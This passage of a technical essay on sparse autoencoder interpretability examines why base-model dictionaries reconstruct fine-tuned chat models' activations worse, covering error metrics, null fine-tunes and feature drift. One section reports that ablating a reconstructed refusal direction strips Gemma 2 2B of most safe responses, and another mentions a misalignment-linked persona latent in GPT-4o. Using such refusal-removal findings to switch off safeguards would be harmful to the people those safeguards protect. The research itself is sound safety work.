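The Qwen2.5 models hardly changed in any of Galichin and colleagues' measurements. The researchers suggest that Qwen's base models had already been trained on many conversations, so the base and chat versions are more alike. This could explain the small model shift, but the small data shift is harder to explain because the Qwen dictionaries, like the others, were trained only on SlimPajama.

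Another possible reason is that FVU is insensitive in these models. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction held 99.87% of the variance in a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, and 99.68% when they excluded the first token of each passage. Even at 99.68%, a 10-point rise in the error on the remaining variance would add only about 0.03 points to the total. If one direction dominates Galichin and colleagues' data in the same way, Qwen's FVU would be tiny in every cell. Measuring FVU again with that direction removed from both models would show whether this is the reason.

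### An example from Mistral-7B

An earlier experiment measured the case that Galichin and colleagues left out, and Lieberum and colleagues cite it as evidence that base dictionaries transfer. In 2024, its researchers trained one dictionary on Mistral-7B and another on the model's instruction-tuned version. Both dictionaries had about 131,000 latents and were trained with an L1 penalty on text from the Pile. The tests used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the Pile and excluded activations with unusually large norms, which made up less than 1% of the total.

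| Dictionary | Model | FVU | MSE | L0 | Increase in loss when spliced in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 31.9% | 1,014 | 95 | 0.12 |
| Source | Target | 39.1% | 1,327 | 126 | 0.10 |
| Target-trained | Target | 30.8% | 1,054 | 101 | 0.08 |

The two dictionaries had about the same FVU on their own models, 31.9% for the source dictionary and 30.8% for the target-trained one. This supports the premise that ordinary error is similar in the two models, at least on this text. On the target model, the source dictionary's FVU was 7.2 points higher than on the source model and 8.3 points higher than the target-trained dictionary's.

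The mean squared error rose by 313, from 1,014 to 1,327. The original researchers didn't divide this into scale and fit, but their figures allow an estimate. It assumes that they computed explained variance in the standard way, by averaging the squared error and the squared distance from the mean over all tokens before dividing. The variance is then the mean squared error divided by FVU:

V_S = 1,014 / 0.319 ≈ 3,179

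V_T = 1,327 / 0.391 ≈ 3,394

Larger variance accounts for 0.319 × (3,394 − 3,179) ≈ 69 of the rise, and worse fit accounts for 3,394 × (0.391 − 0.319) ≈ 244. Computing the two parts in the other order gives 84 and 229. Either way, about three quarters of the rise comes from worse fit.

The assumption is doubtful, though, because the same calculation gives variances of about 3,400 and about a million for the same model and text when the unusually long activations are included. This could happen if the researchers' software computed the ratio for each token and then averaged the ratios. This method and the assumed one tend to give similar results when no activations are extreme. Without the long activations, the target-trained dictionary's figures imply a variance of 1,054 / 0.308 ≈ 3,422 for the target, within 1% of the other estimate. The split of 69 and 244 is therefore reasonable, but only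 as an approximation.

The increase in active latents from 95 to 126 probably masks some of the excess. If extra latents reduce error in Mistral's dictionary roughly as much as they do in the Gemma dictionaries, a third more of them would lower FVU by one or two points. The excess at matched L0 might then be 8 or 9 points instead of 7.2.

On the source model, the target-trained dictionary had an FVU of 47.4%, much worse than the source dictionary's 31.9%. If fine-tuning had only added features without changing the old ones, a dictionary trained on the target should still fit the source fairly well. The poor fit suggests that much of the mismatch comes from changes to existing features, although the dictionary also fired only 72 latents per token on the source. The same researchers found a different pattern in Qwen1.5-0.5B. The source dictionary's FVU was much higher on the target than on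 its own model (40.8% against 25.6%), while the target-trained dictionary's FVU rose only about six points on the source.

They also tested the Mistral dictionaries on the tuned model's responses to about 50 instructions. The source dictionary's FVU rose from 39.1% on the Pile to 50.3% on the responses, and the target-trained dictionary's rose from 30.8% to 45.6%. The gap between them was 4.7 points on the responses, compared with 8.3 on the Pile and 10.3 on the instructions themselves. The source dictionary therefore came closest to the target-trained one on the responses, where features learned for chat might be expected to matter most. The target-trained dictionary had never trained on chat text either, which may be why it did poorly there. The researchers didn't run the source model on this text, so their grid is also missing a cell.

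### Why the spliced loss hardly changes

In the Mistral experiment, the source dictionary's FVU was 7.2 points higher on the target than on the source, but the increase in loss from splicing it in fell slightly, from 0.12 to 0.10. Judged by loss alone, the source dictionary fits the target better than it fits the source. The contrast is greater in Qwen1.5-0.5B, where FVU rose by 15 points but the increase in loss fell from 0.36 to 0.24, less than the 0.43 increase from the dictionary trained on the target.

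*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found a similarly small difference in a properly paired comparison. The researchers ran one Gemma Scope dictionary on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText. Using the dictionary raised the base model's loss by 0.863 and the chat model's by 0.886, and the researchers concluded that the dictionary transfers to the chat model.

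The loss can stay nearly the same while the error grows, partly because the loss depends only on directions that the later layers use to predict the next token of the test text. For example, a direction that makes a chat model refuse harmful requests does little to help it predict the text of web pages, so losing that direction barely increases the loss on that text.

The difference looks even smaller when expressed as a percentage of loss recovered. On the tuned Mistral model, the source dictionary recovered 98.85% and the target-trained one 99.01%. The source dictionary increased the loss by 25% more (0.10 against 0.08), but both increases are small on a scale where 0% recovered corresponds to a loss of 10.37.

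A source dictionary may also offset some of the harm from its errors by pushing activations back towards those of the base model. This could help on the Pile, which Mistral predicted less well after instruction tuning, with its loss rising from 1.51 to 1.70. Something similar seems to happen on user prompts. Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing in a base dictionary sometimes lowered the tuned model's loss on them. Their explanation is that post-training doesn't teach a model to predict what users write. In the earlier experiment, the source dictionary lowered Qwen1.5-0.5B Chat's loss on user prompts by 0.51, while the target-trained one raised it by 2.35, even though the source dictionary had the higher FVU.

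Dictionaries that increase the loss by similar amounts can differ considerably in how well they reconstruct an important direction. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared Gemma Scope base dictionaries with versions trained further on chat conversations. The increase in loss was similar, but the base dictionaries reconstructed the direction that controls refusal with a cosine similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the chat versions. If each reconstruction is scaled to fit as well as possible, the base dictionaries miss 26% of the direction's squared length and the chat versions miss 4%.

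The spliced loss does detect severe failures. In the earlier experiment, moving a dictionary from the first Gemma 2B to its tuned version produced a squared error of about 16 times the variance and raised the loss by 7. A large increase in loss is therefore good evidence of a poor fit, but a small one provides little information about excess error.

### Sampling noise and a null fine-tune

A difference of two or three points needs an error bar, and treating every token as an independent observation makes the bar far too narrow. Tokens in the same document share a topic, a language and often a format, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 documents have 1,000 tokens each and that the errors of any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.02. The variance of the average error is then 1 + 999 × 0.02 ≈ 21 times what it would be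 if the tokens were independent, so the 100,000 tokens give about as precise an average as 4,800 independent ones.

Resampling whole documents deals with this. Delisle and Tan use this method for their confidence intervals, drawing 75 articles with replacement 1,000 times. For excess error, each document's totals from both models should be drawn together so that they stay paired. Each resample gives an FVU for the source, an FVU for the target and the difference between them, and the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. The responses to about 50 instructions in the Mistral experiment amount to only about 50 independent observations, so the 4.7-point gap could be quite imprecise.

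These intervals measure uncertainty about the text, but not about the training run. Another run on the same data with a different random seed might have produced a different excess. Repeating the fine-tuning with a second seed gives some idea of how much the excess varies between runs, but only someone with the resources to train the target again can do this.

This comparison still assumes that ordinary error would have stayed the same. The most direct test is a null fine-tune, in which the researcher trains the source model further on its own kind of data, such as web pages, matching the length and intensity of the target's training. Any change in the null model's error then comes from further training itself, not from what the target learned. If the dictionary leaves 30% of the variance unexplained on the source, 33% on the null model and 35% on the target, only two of the five added percentage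 points can be attributed to the target's particular training.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows how much such a control can matter, though for changes in weights rather than dictionary error. Altaf fine-tuned two small models separately on 10,000 instruction examples, Wikipedia, Python code, and Wikipedia with the words in random order, using the same optimizer settings and number of tokens each time. Stable rank, which is low when a few directions dominate the change in the weights, was far lower for the instruction-tuning update than for random noise. But the updates from Wikipedia and code were about as concentrated, and scrambled text gave the most concentrated update, so the low stable rank does not by itself suggest that alignment leaves a special mark.

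Altaf also trained one model on human preferences twice, once with the original labels and once with half of them swapped at random to remove the preference signal. The two updates had nearly the same shape. Training on the scrambled labels could provide a second null for dictionary error, since the text stays the same.

Random noise added to the weights is a poor substitute for a null fine-tune. In one of Altaf's tests, a random update of the same size as the real one cut a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 60% to 5%. A dictionary's error on that model would be little help in estimating its error after ordinary training. Comparing two identical copies of a model doesn't help much either. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses this test for a dictionary trained jointly on two models, where it is informative because training could produce false differences. An unchanged dictionary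 has the same errors on identical models, so the test would only catch bugs, such as a mismatch in numerical precision.

Matching the null model to the target requires more than equal token counts. In Altaf's experiments, the same number of tokens took about 700 training steps for code and about 1,850 for instructions, because the code files were longer. Low-precision storage can also erase small updates. In a first round of runs, it left 77 to 98% of the weights unchanged. A null model with so few changed weights would make the target's excess error look more meaningful than it is.

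It is also worth checking that the target descends from the source. Altaf compared the weights of released models and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for ordinary pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. For OLMo 2 1B, however, the similarity between the released instruction-tuned model and the main release of the base model was 0.00. The tuned model instead matched a checkpoint published on a separate branch. Anyone who used the main release as the source would have mistaken the difference between two unrelated models for excess error.

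Researchers can't build an exact null for most commercial chat models, because the developers don't publish the full training recipe and repeating it would cost too much. They can still train null models with weight changes of several sizes, plot the dictionary's error against the size of the change, and compare the target's error with the curve at the target's own size of change. This is only a rough control, since two updates of equal size can affect activations very differently.

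## Excess error that needs no new feature

Fine-tuning can cause excess error without giving the target a new feature, because changes to features the source already had can also raise the error, sometimes greatly.

### What counts as a new feature

In the strict sense, a direction v is a new feature if it meets three conditions:

1. The target uses it. Its activations vary along v with something in the text, and changing them along v affects what the later layers compute.
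2. The source does not use it on the same text.
3. The dictionary cannot express it with its usual number of latents.

The third condition mentions the number of latents because 65,000 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions can combine to make practically any vector. To put it exactly, let E_k(x) be the smallest squared error that any combination of at most k latents can leave on the activation x, with no latent at a negative strength. If v has length 1, adding it at strength s should raise this error by about s² on typical activations:

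E_k(x + s v) − E_k(x) ≈ s²

A rough calculation (not from any paper) shows how badly a dictionary can fit an unfamiliar direction. If all directions were random, the closest of the 65,000 latents in a Qwen3-8B dictionary would capture only about 0.5% of a new direction's squared length. Capturing half would take more than 100 latents, and these dictionaries use only 50 or 100 to reconstruct a whole activation. Real features aren't random directions, so a new feature would probably overlap more with the existing latents.

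The second condition needs its own evidence, because the source can use a direction that is missing from the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that dictionaries that differ only in their random seed can share as little as 30% of their latents, so a direction missing from one may well have a latent in another.

### Other causes of excess error

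The examples below use a small dictionary with two latents, in the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). It has no latent for the third coordinate, and its encoder scores each latent by its dot product with the input.

Fine-tuning can shift the average activation. Suppose the dictionary's constant vector is (0, 0, 2), and the dictionary reconstructs the source activation (5, 0, 2) exactly. If fine-tuning adds 1 to the third coordinate on every token, the target's activation is (5, 0, 3) and the squared error is 1 everywhere. Averaging the error vectors reveals the shift, because a constant offset keeps its full size in the average while the error from an occasional feature shrinks. Subtracting the offset from the target's activations should remove the excess error. The offset may still affect the model's behaviour, since researchers steer models by adding the same vector at every token, but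 it doesn't distinguish one piece of text from another.

A change in scale is also easy to check. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) defines γ as the number by which to divide every reconstruction to get the smallest average squared error. A value below 1 means the reconstructions are too short. If γ is 0.95 on the source and 0.85 on the target, part of the excess error comes from reconstructions falling further short on the target.

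Excess error can also arise when the target uses an old feature more strongly. Suppose the third coordinate belongs to a feature that the source already had and the dictionary always missed. If the feature has strength 1 in the source and 2 in the target, it leaves a squared error of 1 in the source and 4 in the target. The two models' errors on the same token point in the same direction and differ only in length. A feature with its own latent can cause the same problem if the latent's direction is slightly off, because the mismatch grows with the feature's strength. In that case, the source should make equally large errors on any tokens where it activates the latent that strongly.

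A TopK dictionary can also produce excess error when an input needs more latents than the dictionary can keep. With a third latent, (0, 0, 1), and a limit of two active latents, the dictionary reconstructs (4, 2, 0) exactly. If the target also activates the third feature, giving (4, 2, 1.5), the dictionary drops the latent with the lowest score and leaves a squared error of 2.25. Allowing one more active latent removes this error, whereas removing error from a new feature would probably take many more.

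Fine-tuning may rotate a feature's direction slightly. Suppose a feature points along (1, 0, 0) in the source and (0.96, 0, 0.28) in the target, a rotation of about 16 degrees. At strength 10, the activation is (9.6, 0, 2.8), and the original two-latent dictionary misses the 2.8, leaving a squared error of 7.84. The missing part appears only when the first latent is active, and is always about 0.29 times that latent's strength. A new feature that occurred only alongside the old one, in a fixed ratio, would produce the same error. But it would carry no information beyond the old latent's strength, so it seems reasonable to call this rotation.

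The encoder's thresholds may also no longer fit the target's activations. With a JumpReLU threshold of 2, the dictionary reconstructs (2.1, 0, 0) exactly. If fine-tuning weakens the feature to 1.9, the latent switches off and the squared error jumps from 0 to 3.61, although the activation has moved by only 0.2. The sign of this mismatch is an error that points along an existing latent whose score is just below its threshold.

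Latents can change much more than the activations they describe. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) trained four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on separate tasks and ran the original model's dictionaries on each. After 2,000 examples of a logical inference task, activations at layer 22 had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the latent strengths had a similarity of only 0.557. Just 50 examples of tool calling reduced the latent similarity at that layer to 0.873.

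Chopra takes this as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of the model's representations. Some of the contrast could come from how the two similarities are calculated. Take the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If the dictionary has the constant vector (10, 0, 0) and one latent for each of the other two coordinates, each activation turns on a different latent, and the latent similarity is 0. Raw activations can therefore be very similar despite a real change, and a low latent similarity doesn't show how large the change is.

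### Separating the encoder from the dictionary

A larger squared error could mean that the encoder chose the wrong latents or that the dictionary lacks the right ones. To separate these causes, a researcher can keep the decoder fixed and search directly for the best sparse code for each activation instead of using the encoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the extra error from using the encoder the "amortization gap".

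Some gap is normal even on the source. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2025) proved that a standard encoder cannot, in general, find accurate sparse codes, even when the problem is solvable.

Researchers can't check every set of 100 latents out of 65,000, so they use greedy methods. Gradient pursuit starts with no latents and adds the one whose direction best matches the remaining error. It then adjusts the strengths of all the latents chosen so far, and repeats until it reaches the allowed number. It can miss the best combination of latents and strengths, so its error is an upper limit on the smallest error possible.

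Gradient pursuit, the slower search, lowered total FVU by only 3 to 5% in tests by Engels and colleagues. They ran it on a source model, Gemma 2 9B, and used the same number of latents for each token as the encoder had. The nonlinear part of the error, which a linear map of the activation cannot predict, stayed almost the same. The researchers suggest that the search mostly corrects simple errors such as shrinkage.

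That experiment didn't include a fine-tuned model, but it is easy to extend to one. The table gives invented FVUs for a source and two possible targets.

| | Encoder's code | Best code found |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 30% | 29% |
| Target A | 35% | 30% |
| Target B | 35% | 34% |

Both targets have five points of excess error. For target A, the search removes five points of error, compared with one on the source, so four points of the excess come from the encoder and one from the dictionary. For target B, the search removes one point, the same as on the source, so all five points of excess remain.

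Rajamanoharan and colleagues divide the encoder's job into detecting which features are present and estimating how strong they are. Refitting only the strengths of the encoder's chosen latents, before running the full search, can show which part has gone wrong. This refit corrects the estimates, and any further improvement from the full search comes from choosing different latents.

Target B's result would still not prove that it has a new feature, because error can remain after the search for other reasons. Fine-tuning may have rotated an existing direction or strengthened something the dictionary always missed, or the search may have been allowed too few latents. The search could also hide part of a new feature by approximating it with unrelated latents that happen to point in roughly the right direction. It should use only non-negative strengths, as the dictionary does, or it will find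 codes that no encoder could produce.

### Large changes that raise the error everywhere

Another way to examine the excess is to train the source dictionary a little further on the target and see how much of the error disappears. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, call the removable part a staleness penalty. They analyse it with a linear autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of directions and discards the rest. In the simplest case, with two dimensions and one direction kept, the penalty is

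(λ₁ − λ₂) sin²θ

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the larger and smaller variances of the new activations along their two main directions, and θ is the angle between the old best direction and the new one. In the rotation example above, λ₁ is 100 if the feature has an average squared strength of 100 and a mean of zero, λ₂ is 0, and the penalty is 7.84, the same as the error calculated there.

The experiments used Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Over five generations, the researchers trained each model on text written by its predecessor. As a control, which comparisons with a target usually lack, they trained a second line of models on real text with the same number of tokens and steps. The original dictionaries fitted the synthetic-text line progressively worse than the real-text line. In Gemma, this gap was small at layer 5 and large at layer 19. Further training of the dictionaries removed most of the gap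 in Pythia and nearly all of it in Gemma.

Gupte and colleagues conclude that the old dictionaries had become misaligned with activations that a sparse dictionary could still describe well. This seems right, but it doesn't show whether the features were old, because further training can assign a latent to a new feature as well as turn an existing latent by a few degrees. Even in the linear analysis, a new direction with enough variance would count towards the staleness penalty. Each line of models also had only one training run.

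In Pythia, classifiers that used all of the repaired dictionaries' latents recovered, but those that used only the one to five most relevant latents remained worse than on the real-text models. A dictionary's error can return to normal while its latents become harder to interpret. For example, two latents at right angles can reconstruct a plane equally well after both turn by 45 degrees, but a concept that one of them represented is then split between both.

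The first version of Gemma 2B is the hardest case for arguments from excess error. A base dictionary's squared error on the tuned model was about 16 times the variance. Fine-tuning had changed the model's weights unusually heavily, and dictionaries in the same experiment transferred much better between the Mistral models and between the Qwen models.

A second group tried a base dictionary on a Gemma 2B model tuned first for instructions and then for Python code, and on a Mistral-7B tuned for mathematics.

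| | Gemma 2B, Python | Mistral-7B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity of activations | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| FVU, source to target | 3% to 1,127% | 32% to 42% |
| L0, source to target | 54 to 85 | 83 to 90 |
| Increase in loss when spliced in, source to target | 0.51 to 4.21 | 0.15 to 0.16 |

Missing features alone can't explain an FVU of 1,127%. A feature that the dictionary lacks and that occurs on a small share of tokens adds nearly as much to the variance as to the error, so such omissions can't push the FVU far above 100%. An error 11 times the variance requires either a large constant offset or a reconstruction that adds components that aren't in the activation.

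Some latents seemed to fire falsely on the Python model. About 48% of the latents never fired on the source model in a sample of 256,000 tokens, but only 0.1% never fired on the Python model. The revived latents that the researchers examined fired weakly, though, so they probably explain little of the error. About a tenth of the ordinary latents still behaved similarly in both models, with correlations above 0.8. We can't infer from the size of the error whether the Python model has thousands of new features or none.

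### The case for feature drift

Most chat models stay much closer to their source. For these, the main alternative to new features is feature drift, a change in when or how strongly existing features activate. Galichin and colleagues tested this by running the source and target models on the same 10 million tokens of pretraining text. They selected the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were a median of 13.0% of tokens in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late layers across six model pairs.

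On these tokens, they first calculated an explained ratio:

ER = mean ‖x_T − Sae(x_T)‖² / mean ‖x_T − x_S‖²

A ratio below 1 means that the target's activation is closer to its reconstruction than to the source's activation. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The overlap in active latents, which is the number active in both models divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active latents, this range means they share between about 18 and 67.

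The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes which existing features activate. Their results show that the dictionary captures some of what changed, but don't rule out new features. Suppose the source activation is (10, 0, 0) and the target's is (8, 4, 3), where the third coordinate is a new feature with no latent. The cosine similarity is 0.85, so the token would pass their filter. If the dictionary misses only the third coordinate, the squared error is 9. The squared distance between the models is 29, which gives a ratio of 0.31. A new feature could therefore cause all of the error even when the ratio is at the favourable end of their range.

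The overlap is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Chopra's results suggest that latents can change considerably after light training, and the paper gives no overlap for tokens where the two models stay close. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that a poor fit could cause a low overlap, but rule this out because the FVU is only moderately worse on chat models. However, that FVU is an average over all tokens. If the error rose by 20 points on 15% of tokens and not at all on the rest, the average would rise by only 3 points, assuming similar variance across tokens.

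### The refusal direction

Galichin and colleagues' more detailed evidence concerns refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Galichin and colleagues calculated this direction at layer 15 by subtracting the chat model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. If fine-tuning built refusal from existing features, a modest number of the source dictionary's latents should be able to reproduce the direction.

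They chose the latents whose activity rose most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. They then fitted the refusal direction as a non-negative weighted sum of these latents.

| Latents used | Cosine, chosen on the chat model | Cosine, chosen on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
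| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents were the same in both sets. Removing the direction partially reconstructed from the chat model's latents reduced the chat model's share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as low as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. When the direction was reconstructed from the latents chosen on the base model, removing it left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

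This is good evidence that existing latents take part in refusal. But a cosine of 0.51 means that 64 latents capture only 26% of the direction's squared length. The other 74% could contain a new feature, and the intervention can't rule that out, because a partial copy of a direction may be enough to disrupt the behaviour. The comparison between the two sets is also imperfect, because the base model received the instructions in a different format and its latents gave a direction further from the true one, which might explain the weaker effect.

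The missing 74% isn't strong evidence for a new feature either. The method selected latents by their activity, so a different 64 might fit better. It also excluded latents that fire more on harmless instructions, which could have improved the fit if they were given negative strengths. The Gemma Scope base dictionaries reached a cosine of 0.86 with all their active latents available, although they were different dictionaries and that test measured reconstruction differently.

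The text used to train the dictionary could also explain the poor fit. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda, 2024) trained four dictionaries for Qwen1.5-0.5B, one for each combination of model (base or chat) and dataset (the Pile or LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations). The dictionary trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with the Pile. Of the two dictionaries trained on the chat model, the Pile version needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct this direction better than a single latent from the conversation version.

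Galichin and colleagues' source dictionaries were trained mostly on web text, where harmful requests to an assistant are presumably rare. Their poor reconstruction of refusal may therefore be due to their training data. The Qwen result also suggests that the base model already used something close to the refusal direction when processing conversations, in which case refusal would not meet the second condition for a new feature. However, that result comes from one small model, and Qwen's base models may have been pretrained on many conversations.

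### New behaviour without excess error

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour without raising the error. Suppose a dictionary has accurate latents for both coordinates, and fine-tuning changes an activation from (4, 0) to (4, 5). The target now strongly activates a previously inactive feature, but the dictionary reconstructs both activations exactly, so the excess error is zero.

Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o is a behaviour of this kind, because the dictionary that Wang and colleagues used already had the toxic persona latent. The researchers screened the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning and picked out 10 that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. In the models they analysed, they could tell misaligned models from aligned ones by how much the most relevant latents' activity rose on a single prompt. Someone who looked only for excess error could have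 missed this rise, because a direction that the dictionary reconstructs well can become much more active without adding much error.

The target might also learn to treat a combination of old features as a single concept. If it starts using the direction (0.6, 0.8), a dictionary with latents for the two coordinates reconstructs that direction exactly at any strength, provided both latents can be active at once. By the definition above, this isn't a new feature, although the concept may be new to the model. Measuring which latents fire together, as Chen and colleagues did, would be a better way to look for such combinations than measuring error.

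## Linearly predictable and nonlinear error

Two errors of the same size can differ in how well a linear map predicts them from the activation. If a dictionary has no latent for some feature, its error contains a copy of part of the activation, which a linear map can often recover. When the encoder turns on the wrong latents, the error depends on thresholds and on competition between latents, which a linear map reproduces badly. Engels and colleagues used this difference to split ordinary error into a linearly predictable part and a remainder. Splitting the error of both the source and target models this way can show which part grew during fine-tuning and whether the growth follows a pattern the source already had.

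### Fitting the linear map

The split starts with a regression. For activations with d coordinates, the researcher finds the d-by-d matrix b* and the constant vector c that minimise

mean ‖e − (b* x + c)‖²

over a large sample of tokens. The two parts of the error are then

linear error = b* x + c

nonlinear error = e − (b* x + c)

In a least-squares fit the remainder is uncorrelated with the prediction, so the average squared lengths of the two parts add up to the mean squared error. Dividing by the variance of the activations gives

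FVU = linear FVU + nonlinear FVU

nonlinear FVU = mean ‖x − Sae(x) − b* x − c‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

These sums are exact on the tokens used for the fit and approximate on new ones.

Suppose a dictionary reconstructs the first coordinate of a two-coordinate activation and misses the second. Its error on (4, 2) is (0, 2). The best linear map, b*, copies the second coordinate and ignores the first, so all the error is linearly predictable. Nonlinear error is whatever such a map fails to predict and, as Shi and colleagues point out, need not consist of nonlinear features.

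### How much of a missing feature the map can recover

Suppose the dictionary misses a feature with direction f, of length 1, and reconstructs the rest of the activation, r, perfectly. If s is the feature's strength on a token, then x = s f + r and e = s f. To predict the error, the map has to read s from x. Any linear readout is a direction a, which we can scale so that a · f = 1. It returns

a · x = s + a · r

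The second term is interference from the other features. If s is uncorrelated with r, the best readout is the one with the least interference, and the share of the feature's variance that ends up in the linear error is

R² = v / (v + u)

where v is the variance of s and u is the variance of the interference that remains.

If the missing feature is orthogonal to everything else, u is zero and the error is entirely linear. Engels and colleagues rely on a version of this argument. When the missing features occupy a subspace orthogonal to the learned ones, b* recovers them completely and leaves only the error the dictionary introduces on features it has learned.

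Real features overlap, so u is rarely zero, and when it isn't zero, the feature's frequency matters a great deal. The table applies the formula to a feature of strength 4, with u set to an invented value of 0.04.

| Share of tokens with the feature | Variance of its strength, v | Share that becomes linear error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.76 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.16 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.016 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 0.0016 | 4% |

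The interference has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so a threshold at 2 would detect the feature almost perfectly in every row. But a linear map can't apply a threshold. If it gives the direction full weight, it copies interference into its prediction on every token, so for a rare feature its error is lower if it predicts almost nothing. A missing feature therefore appears mostly as linear error if it is common, but can appear mostly as nonlinear error if it is rare.

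### Evidence from source models

Engels and colleagues fitted b* for dictionaries on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using the same activations as for their predictions of error size. The R² on held-out activations ranged from 15% to 72%. It was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents, as expected if these dictionaries miss fewer features.

These values are averages over coordinates, and Shi and colleagues warn that they are not the share of the total error that the map explains. If one coordinate of the error has variance 9 and an R² of 0.9, and another has variance 1 and an R² of 0.1, the average R² is 0.5, but the map explains 82% of the total variance. Nonlinear FVU is safer for comparing a source with a target because it weights each coordinate by its variance.

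At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, in dictionaries with about 60 active latents, nonlinear FVU stayed near 0.12 as width grew from 16 thousand to a million latents, so nearly all the reduction in error came from the linear part. The fitted curve for total FVU levels off at 0.186, which would leave about 0.07 of linear error however wide the dictionary became. Nonlinear FVU was also flat in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, but in other layers it fell somewhat with width. It also fell when more latents were active, so both parts of the error, like the total, need to be compared at matched L0.

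b* appears to do more than undo shrinkage. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short, and a dictionary whose only fault was to return 0.9x would leave an error of 0.1x, which a linear map predicts perfectly. The linear error would then have a cosine similarity of 1 with the activation, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5. Missing features alone would produce a similar value. If a dictionary omits features that are at right angles to the rest and hold 19% of the activation's squared length, the cosine similarity between the omitted part and the activation is √0.19, or about 0.44. The 19% figure is roughly the linear share of the variance for the 16-thousand-latent dictionary.

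To test whether the linear and nonlinear error differ in kind, the researchers trained a new dictionary on each, using about 100 million tokens. Both parts came from the error of a single Gemma Scope dictionary and were about equal in size. The dictionary trained on the linear error had an FVU of 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote an explanation of each of 1,000 random latents and used it to predict where the latent would fire. The predictions were about five points better for latents from the linear-error dictionary.

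Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. The new dictionaries left more than half the variance of each part unexplained, so even the linear error isn't simply a short list of missing features. The linear error is a linear function of the whole activation, including features the dictionary already has, so the experiment doesn't rule out that some of the interpretable latents are old features that leaked through b*.

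The nonlinear part also affects the model's output, so an increase in nonlinear error on a target is not harmless noise. When the researchers added one part of the error back to the spliced reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part, though the linear part may have helped slightly more than its size would predict.

Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part consists mostly of mistakes the dictionary introduces. To test this on activations with known contents, they treated a dictionary's reconstructions as the original activations. They deleted latents to imitate missing features and added random noise at two points. Noise added to the reconstruction, which represents introduced mistakes, correlated at 0.90 with the nonlinear estimate. Noise added to the activation itself, which represents dense structure, correlated at 0.98 with the estimate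 of dense structure and only 0.14 with the nonlinear estimate.

A second version of the test failed. The researchers built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and removed some of the directions to imitate missing features. They added no noise, so all the error came from missing features, and they expected the linear map to recover it however many directions they removed. Instead, the unexplained variance followed a parabola, peaking when they removed an intermediate share of the directions.

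A short calculation (not from the paper) produces the same shape. Suppose missing and known features are both spread evenly over all dimensions, and the missing ones hold a share p of the variance. No direction then separates the two groups, so the best map predicts e ≈ p x. This leaves

nonlinear FVU = p (1 − p)

With p = 0.3, the nonlinear FVU is 0.21 and the linear FVU is 0.09, although all of the error comes from missing linear features. Error on real activations seems easier to separate, since a Gemma dictionary with a total FVU of 0.31 had a nonlinear FVU of only 0.12. Some of that 0.12 could still come from missing features.

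### The split on a source and a target

The closest published comparison keeps the model fixed and changes the dictionary. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, then compared them with Gemma Scope's general dictionaries. The medical dictionaries explained 15 to 20% more variance, and a linear map predicted less of their error. The researchers conclude that general dictionaries leave out linear features specific to medicine. They also report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical dictionaries. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the nonlinear remainder as smaller, because nonlinear FVU measures the remainder's size relative to the activations, not the error.

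Those experiments did not use a fine-tuned model, so the extra linear error of the general dictionaries came from unfamiliar text. On a medical target, the same dictionaries would probably have a lot of linear error even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

The following test (not taken from any paper) extends the split to a source-target pair:

1. Run both models on identical tokens and divide the documents into a fitting set and a test set.
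2. Fit a map from the source's activations to the source's errors, and freeze it.
3. Fit a second map, of the same kind and on the same tokens, from the target's activations to the target's errors.
4. On the test set, apply both maps to the target and measure how much of its error each one leaves.

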